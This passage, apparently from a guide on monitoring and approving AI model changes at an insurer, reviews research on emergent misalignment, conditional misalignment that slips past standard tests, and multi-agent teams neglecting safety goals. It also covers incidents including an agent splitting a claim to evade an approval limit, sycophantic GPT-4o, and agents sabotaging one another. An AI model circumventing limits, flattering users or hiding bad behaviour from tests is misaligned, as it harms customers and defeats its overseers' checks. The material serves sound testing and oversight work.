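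The contract should also expressly permit the monitoring. Six of the nine suppliers had terms that restricted benchmarking or building competing products, and some of the wording was broad enough to discourage outside testing. A small insurer may not be able to get any of these terms from a large supplier, but it can still run the daily check and keep a second model tested and ready, or host an open-weight model itself and decide when to change it.

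## Finding behaviour that nobody specified

An updated model can pass all the insurer's tests and still do something that none of them covers. The agent that split a €1,400 claim into three would have passed, because the insurer tested for wrong rejections and misdirected letters but not for splitting. People call such behaviour emergent, but they also use the word for two other things, and each of the three involves a different failure to predict.

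| What emerged | What came as a surprise | Who failed to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| An ability that large models have and small ones lack | The size at which it appeared | Researchers extrapolating from small models |
| Bad behaviour of many kinds after training on one narrow task | The spread to unrelated questions | The researchers who did the training, and others they surveyed |
| A bad result from a group of agents | Agents that did well alone did worse together | Anyone who had tested only single agents |

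### Abilities that appear as models grow

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric might produce the sudden jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose a test asks a model to copy ten fields from an invoice and counts the invoice as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each field right independently with probability $p$, the score is $p^{10}$.

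| Chance that one field is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the 50% model and the 95% model would think that the ability had come from nowhere.

This probably explains many of the jumps, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some smooth measures don't measure the ability itself. On a multiple-choice test, for example, the probability a model assigns to the right option can rise because it has learned to answer with one of the four letters, even if it still can't tell which is right. The paper found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls below a certain point, even with continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025),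 a survey, also lists tasks where performance still jumps, such as modular arithmetic.

The all-or-nothing measure is often the right one for an insurer anyway, because a payment with nine correct fields and the wrong account number goes to the wrong person.

Researchers can now forecast some of these jumps in small language models. In the experiments described in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a known internal change comes before a particular ability. The researchers watched for that change and used it to forecast when the ability would appear, about 15% of the training run in advance. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in 39 of 40 cases. The researchers don't claim that the method works for frontier models, and it requires someone to name the ability and know its precursor beforehand.

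The evidence on forecasting the abilities of larger models is mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple curve as training compute grows under controlled conditions, but that the later stages of training create large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably to new models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss have similar abilities if the mix of training data stays the same. Forecasts should therefore work best for a developer that trains a series of models on the same data.

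The insurer has no such series, so it has to test each new model for abilities that its safeguards rely on the model lacking. If the old model couldn't write a working database query, the insurer may not have restricted its access to the database.

### Broad changes after narrow training

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that hackers could exploit. The data did not label the code as insecure. When the tuned model rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100, the researchers started asking it about other subjects. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested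 poisoning a husband with antifreeze.

The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). It gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers had picked those questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. On a larger set they had registered in advance, the tuned model's rate was about 6%, which is the better estimate.

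They also trained several comparison models. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and apparently neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second result suggested that the apparent intent mattered more than the code itself. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did.

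The blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, as saying that his team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the results and found that they had not expected them. He was replying to people who said afterwards that the result was obvious.

Later replications found that the effect is real but varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it under both random seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found it in all four models they tested, including two large Qwen models. Training on insecure code cut GPT-4.1's alignment score from 93 to 42 out of 100, while training on secure code left it at 94. For one Qwen model, even secure code lowered the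 score from 93 to 82, so a study without that comparison would have overstated the effect of the insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. A few good examples seemed to correct its models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-4o's activations for patterns that had become stronger after training on bad advice. One of these patterns was also active on text about morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

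Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model simply switches to an evil persona. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's activations. After training, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, cut the effect by about half on average, with the content unchanged.

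Both explanations may be partly right, since one concerns what changes inside the model and the other concerns where the change shows. Distance is more useful for choosing test questions because testers can use it before training starts to decide where to look.

It also helps to explain why a fix can appear to work when it hasn't. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples, and the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the code. In another test, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless data. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. GPT-4.1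 trained on the "educational" data from the original study also misbehaved when the questions contained cues from its training.

Stopping training earlier may be a better remedy. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect, they could avoid it this way and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on old letters, some of them written after a former manager told staff to discourage valid claims. The insurer should ask the tuned model about subjects other than claims, both in ordinary chat and in the format of the letters. It should also train a second copy of the original model on only the fair letters, for comparison. It should list each kind of bad answer separately in the results, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of bad answers can behave badly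 in quite different ways.

### Agents that do worse together

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason.

In the main experiment, a single agent or a team of nine had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted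 to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, software from a team of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software from a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither the model's general ability nor its result on one task would have predicted its result on the other.

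Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. The project manager had divided the work into eight parts. Agents in the team were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and they were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points. On the recommender, the same adjustment explained 16% of the gap, which could be chance. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed how the agents behaved, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

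Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole product, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single-agent level.

All the agents were Claude models, and the goals were impossible by design, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary work. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

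Those agents shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied competing agents that serve different people. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

| What the users share | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
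|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen on time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The fourth setting involved group orders and bookings in which one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

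The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and inaction became more common as teams grew. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With group orders, someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read the message by the time it paid.

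Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed group orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, but 46% succeeded when rerun with no change, so the block itself added about 27 percentage points. An engineer who fixes an agent and reruns only the failed case could easily credit the fix with a success that was due to chance.

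More communication isn't always better. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because they could still read shared notes about each patient. The scenarios were written to create conflict, so the insurer can't use these figures to estimate how often its own agents will fail. It can use them to help decide what to test before it gives every claimant a separate agent and has all the agents compete for the same few plumbers.

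Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice at the same time. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents competing for a limited job queue sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 of them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine agents divided work between two services better when each agent received its own random number than when all nine received the same one.

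### How to look for a failure that has no test

To look for signs of an unknown failure, the insurer can group its live cases by what happened in them.

1. Take the full record of each case, including the agent's tool calls. The customers whose claims the agent split wrote perfectly ordinary messages.
2. Use software to convert each record into a list of numbers, so that similar records get similar numbers, and group the ones that are close together.
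3. Read a few cases from each group and give it a name.
4. Compare the outcomes of the groups, and investigate any difference that has no obvious explanation.

Suppose the insurer pays 90% of claims, but finds a group of 300 claims, all from customers who made several small claims on one day, and all paid. At the usual rate, about 30 would have gone unpaid. Reading ten of the cases would probably reveal the splitting. If the insurer had grouped claims only by topic, these would have been mixed in with other claims about flooded kitchens. Grouping also misses rare behaviour, since something that happens ten times a year won't form a group. And with many groups, some will look unusual by chance.

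Rare behaviour is easier to find by reviewing the strangest cases, such as those with the most tool calls, the longest running time or the least resemblance to any group. This method misses failures that look normal. For example, if an assistant applies the same outdated policy to thousands of claims, none of them stands out.

A random sample can catch both kinds, given enough time. If a behaviour occurs in one case in 1,000 and someone reads 50 random cases a week, the chance of seeing it at least once in a year is 93%. If the reader recognises it only half the time, the chance of catching it falls to 73%. The sample also has to be drawn from cases where the behaviour can occur. The insurer's monitoring plan samples only rejections, so it would never include the split claims, all of which were paid. The insurer should add some paid claims to the sample.

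A language model can read far more cases than a person can, and the insurer could require it to quote the text that supports each finding, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. But a model told to look for five named problems may miss a sixth. The insurer should also have the model list anything the agent did that nobody had asked for, and have a person check a sample of the cases the model did not flag.

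Customers' reports can reveal harm that the insurer's own staff would not recognise, such as a letter that makes sense to a claims handler but leads customers to abandon valid claims. However, customers who give up may not report the problem, and customers don't complain when their claims are paid too easily. Claims handlers are more likely to notice claims that were paid too easily, so they need a quick way to report something odd without having to prove that it is a fault.

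Public incident databases record failures at other organisations. An engineer can read an entry and ask whether the insurer's system could fail in the same way. Entries based on news reports tend to over-represent dramatic cases and leave out technical details. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the entries without knowing how often people used the system.

A limited trial exposes the system to real customers while claims handlers still approve every payment. It can reveal problems that no invented scenario contains, but a short trial will probably miss rare problems and can miss those that depend on scale. In the computing budget experiment, a trial with four agents would have given little warning that nearly all the agents in a team of 16 would stop taking part. Fraudsters also need time to learn how a new system works, so a first month with little fraud is weak evidence that the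 system can resist it.

### From a discovery to a permanent test

If the insurer responds to the split claim only by telling the agent not to split claims, it won't know whether the instruction worked or whether the next model will follow it. Anthropic's report describes a better approach, which is to turn the odd event into a test that can be repeated for every new model. After seeing a conflict between agents in real use, the researchers recreated it by giving three agents contradictory instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages. They ran this test 120 times per model and recorded how each run ended. Agents sabotaged one another in many runs, but 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, a newer model, ended in a truce.

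The insurer could turn its own discovery into a test as follows.

1. Save the full record and rebuild the case in a copy of the system that can't make real payments.
2. Run it enough times to measure how often the agent splits the claim. Suppose it does so in 20% of runs.
3. State the rule that the agent broke in general terms. "Don't make three claims out of one" is too narrow, because the agent could make two. A better rule is that payments for one event must not exceed €500 in total without human review.
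4. Write variations with other amounts, kinds of damage and delays between payments. Include customers who really did have two separate accidents, or a fix that blocks every second claim will appear to work.
5. Make the fix and run everything again. If the original case now passes 30 times in a row, the chance of that happening at the old rate is only about 0.1%.
6. Add the cases to the tests that every later version must pass, and keep some of them away from the engineers who adjust the instructions.

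The fourth step matters most. The models that Dubiński and colleagues studied passed the standard tests because the questions lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. Some of the insurer's variations should therefore keep the details of the original case, such as the instruction to settle claims quickly, while others change them.

The insurer can guard against this failure, not just test for it, with a few lines of ordinary software that add up all payments for the same event before applying the €500 limit. The agent may still try to split claims, but this will not get around the limit. The software depends on recognising which claims belong to the same event, so the insurer still needs the test.

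### Could anyone have foreseen it?

After such a failure, the insurer's managers may say that nobody could have predicted it, and they would be partly right. No one could have known that the agent would split that customer's claim into three on that day. The researchers surveyed before the insecure-code study didn't expect its results, and in Srinivasan and colleagues' study, results on one task didn't predict results on the other. Nobody can list everything a system might do when it chooses its own methods.

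Auditors have long known that people split purchases to stay below an approval limit. Anyone who gives an agent a target and a spending limit can predict that it may find a way around the limit, even without knowing which way. Diffusion of responsibility is also an old idea, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite 1968 experiments on human bystanders. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents selling the same product matched each other's prices to the penny, even when they couldn't send messages. Nobody could have predicted the price, but competition authorities have worried about this kind of behaviour for decades. Catalogues of such failures now exist for organisations that use agents. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers failures in how agents interact and the controls for them.

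A class of failure is useful only if it points to a test or control that the insurer could have afforded beforehand. "The agent may get around a spending limit" meets this standard because it leads directly to adding up the payments. The managers could reply that everything is foreseeable if the class is broad enough, but a class like "the AI might do something harmful" is so broad that it doesn't help to prevent any particular failure.

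The answer also depends on the date. In 2024, an insurer that fine-tuned a model on bad letters had little reason to test its answers on unrelated subjects. By late 2026, after a paper in *Nature* and several replications, skipping that test would be hard to justify. Whether a court would call the failure foreseeable is a separate question. The insurer should keep a dated list of the classes of failure it considered before release, with the control chosen for each or the reason for having none. If a failure later occurs outside those classes, the managers can at least show that they looked for problems before release.

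## Approving, staging and reversing changes

A fix can cause a new failure. For example, the software that adds up all payments for one event might treat two real accidents as one and block a customer's second claim. The insurer therefore needs to decide what counts as a change and have a procedure that covers repairs as well as upgrades.

### What counts as a change

Anything that could alter a verdict should count, whether or not it touches the model.

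| Part | A change that looks harmless | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Retraining on last year's claims | Make the assistant stricter about a kind of damage that was rare last year |
| Instructions | "Keep your reasoning short" | Make the assistant skip a policy clause |
| Default settings | Less reasoning effort, for faster replies | Cause errors on complicated claims |
| Memory handling | Deleting old messages to save money | Lose the date of the damage |
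| Retrieval data | Uploading the new policy wording | Apply it to customers with older policies |
| Tools | A new version of the policy look-up | Return amounts in cents instead of euros |
| Routing | Sending short claims to a cheaper model | Give worse decisions to customers who write briefly |
| Hardware | Moving to newer GPUs | Flip verdicts that were nearly tied |

The supplier may make some of these changes without notice, in which case the insurer can start the procedure only after detecting them. For the insurer's own changes, the length of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. In April 2026, a 22-word instruction made Anthropic's coding agent measurably worse. The insurer will still be tempted to check an edited sentence less closely than a new model.

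### From a proposal to full release

Suppose the supplier charges by the token, and an engineer at the insurer wants to add a line telling the assistant to keep its reasoning short.

1. **Description.** The engineer writes down the exact edit, the model version it applies to, the expected effect and how to undo it. Here the bill should fall by a fifth and the verdicts should stay the same.
2. **Risk class.** This depends on the worst likely failure and whether the insurer could reverse it. A new logo on the letters is low risk. The line about reasoning is medium risk because it can change verdicts. Raising the €500 limit is high risk because fraudsters rarely return money.
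3. **Regression tests.** The engineer runs the old and new versions on the same past claims, including every case that the insurer saved after an earlier failure.
4. **Approval.** Someone other than the engineer decides, after seeing the results and hearing any doubts from people who tried the new version.
5. **Canary release.** The new version handles claims from a random 5% of customers. Each customer always gets the same version.
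6. **Waiting period.** The share stays at 5% until the slowest problem that matters has had time to appear.
7. **Wider release.** The share rises to 25% and then 100%, with the same checks at each stage.
8. **Rollback.** The insurer returns to the old version if a condition it wrote down before the canary release occurs, such as one misdirected letter.

*Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends releasing medical AI in stages, with stopping rules fixed in advance.

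A 5% canary release at this insurer covers about 100 claims a week. If the change raised the rejection rate from 5% to 10%, the insurer would need about 185 claims, or about two weeks, to have an 80% chance of noticing. Noticing a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% would take about 16 weeks, even if someone checked every verdict. A canary release is therefore useful for finding large faults and problems missing from the test claims, while regression tests have to find the small faults. The canary release also limits the damage, since a fault that would cause 200 wrong rejections a week at full release causes only 10.

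### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the old version gets 80% of test claims right and the new one would get 77% right in the long run. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests each version on its own random set of claims, each set needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.160+0.177)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

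claims, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many claims. With only 300 claims per version, the insurer could reliably detect nothing smaller than a fall of about ten points.

A paired test runs both versions on the same claims, so a set that happens to contain many hard claims is equally hard for both. Only the claims on which one version is right and the other wrong can show which is better. If $b$ claims got worse and $c$ got better, McNemar's test calculates

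$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 claims right and the new one gets 770. If the two versions were tested on separate sets of claims, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 10% of the time. If they were tested on the same claims, and 60 went from right to wrong while 30 went from wrong to right, $z$ is 3.2, which chance would produce about 0.2% of the time.

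A paired test needs roughly $7.84 \times s / 0.03^2$ claims, where $s$ is the share of claims on which exactly one version is right. If $s$ is 9%, the insurer needs about 780 claims, and if it is 5%, about 440. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, $s$ would be about 34% and pairing would not reduce the number of claims needed. Random variation also raises $s$, because two runs of an unchanged assistant give different answers on some claims. Running each claim several times and averaging the results reduces this variation.

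A test that finds no significant difference between two versions may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by setting the largest acceptable fall in performance in advance and passing the new version only if the data rule out a larger one. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) used such a test on Fibresolve, a product that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. They ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version caught 37 cases instead of 34, and wrongly flagged 26 patients instead of 29.

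The 95% interval for the change in the share of cases caught ran from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 9.1, and the company had allowed a fall of up to 10. That allowance is generous, because the old version caught only 41% of cases, so a new version could have caught nearly a quarter fewer and stayed within it. The study's McNemar test gave a p-value of 1.00, but this doesn't show that the versions are equally good, because the test apparently compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both. The figures imply that the new version corrected the results of eight patients and got two wrong that the old version had right. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

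If a language model grades the test answers, the insurer should keep the grader's version fixed too, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the assistant. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set no thresholds for validating such graders. The paper proposes that if a grader helped select an update to a medical device, the manufacturer should also document an independent clinical evaluation.

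### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

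The offline tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good test results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

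The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying not to cause new problems.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had rewarded the model for getting. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The insurer could make the same mistake by judging a canary release on customer satisfaction, since an assistant that paid every claim would score very well.

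OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. Vague doubts are too common for each one to block a release, but a doubt can justify a short delay while someone turns it into a test. In this case, testers could have written 100 prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and run both versions on them. If the new version had wrongly agreed on 25 prompts where the old one hadn't, and the reverse had happened on only 5, OpenAI would have had strong evidence within a day or so that the new version was more sycophantic.

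### Three changes that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes. The underlying models had not changed, and customers who used them directly through the API were unaffected.

| Change | Dates in use | Purpose | Effect |
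|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | To shorten waits that made the program appear frozen | Users found it less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | To make resuming a session faster and cheaper | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things |
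| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | To make a wordy new model, Opus 4.7, more concise | The quality of its code fell |

Internal tests did show that the first change made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile, but users disagreed. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the default determined the quality that most users got.

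The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which quick tests never produce. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

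Several weeks of testing the instruction to write briefly showed no fall in scores. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each (ablation). One test showed a 3% drop for both models. If the success rate was around 80%, that drop is close to the one in the sample-size example, and a test with a few hundred tasks would usually not detect it.

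The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and erratic decline. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The overlap could also have misled anyone who tested one suspected cause at a time. When Anthropic restored the old reasoning effort on 7 April, the caching bug remained for three more days, so continuing complaints would have made it seem that the first change wasn't a cause.

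Users had useful evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude Code had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away. But Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early replies had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

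Some customers suspected that Anthropic's real aim was to save computing power. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, and outsiders can't check its motives. But all three changes would tend to reduce computation, as would the insurer's line about short reasoning. Anyone who proposes such a change should have to show that quality hasn't fallen.

Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and continue the ablations. It also says it will add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence, and have more of its staff use the public version.

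The GPT-4o update shows why the insurer should also test changes together. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, which is usually too many to test. The insurer can instead test the full bundle and then the bundle with each change removed in turn, which takes six set-ups. This will find most harmful changes, though it can miss a fault that two changes each cause on their own.

### Who may change the instructions

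Three incidents at xAI in 2025 show how a chatbot's instructions can change without proper approval. In February an employee added a line to the instructions for Grok, the company's chatbot, telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users spotted the line because xAI let them read Grok's instructions, and that the company then removed it.

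At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed Grok's instructions, causing it to bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that someone had circumvented its review process. It promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the instructions on GitHub.

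xAI attributed Grok's behaviour in July to an update to other code, which accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI used ablations to find the lines responsible. These included instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

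xAI already had a rule that people must seek review, and it did not prevent the May change. The insurer's software should instead refuse to use an instruction until a second person has approved it. Even that might not have stopped the July failure, since a reviewer could have approved the code without realising which instructions it would bring back. The insurer should therefore approve the complete instructions that reach the model. It can store a hash of the approved text and have the software block anything that doesn't match. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders notice a bad change, but only after it has gone live.

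### Changes approved in advance

Full approval for every routine update would be slow. As an alternative, US law lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), isn't binding. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

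- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic and applies to every device.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

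Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting a device to a particular group of patients within its approved use. The plan can't change the device's intended purpose. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device unlawful to sell.

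Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports 43 plans among 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). These counts are hard to reconcile because they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers probably used different lists or definitions. Nobody has established why uptake is low. One likely reason is that a manufacturer must know what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on EU device law, says this is often impossible for innovative devices.

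Generative AI makes this harder because a device may run on another company's model. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices in 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering several ways to handle changes, including updates by the model's developer. These range from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before each change, and include advance plans.

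The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

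Suppose a life insurer documents that it will retrain its pricing model every quarter, with the same inputs and pass marks. Retraining within those limits would not be a substantial modification. Also using the model to decide claims probably would be, because that is a new purpose. Cases between these are less clear because, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be.

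Neither set of rules is likely to cover the household claims assistant, but the insurer can borrow the idea. It could approve a plan for monthly updates to the policy documents and scheduled retraining of the fraud classifier, with fixed tests for each. Updates that pass would need no further meeting, and any other change would go through the whole procedure. The insurer can't list its supplier's future changes in the plan, but it can decide in advance which tests an updated model must pass.

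### The cost of slow change

Suppose a known fault makes the assistant reject 20 valid claims a week, and an engineer has a fix. If the full procedure takes four weeks, the assistant will reject another 80 valid claims in that time. Say the fix has a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that adds 50 wrong rejections a week for two weeks before anyone catches it. Releasing the fix immediately would then cause 10 wrong rejections on average, far fewer than the 80 caused by waiting.

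The calculation changes if the fix could expose customers' bank details, or if the change only improves the style of the letters. As a third option, the insurer may be able to protect customers immediately by sending all proposed rejections to claims handlers while it tests the fix. If it cannot do this, an emergency procedure can reduce the checks to a short test and one approver, with a small canary release and the full tests to follow within days.

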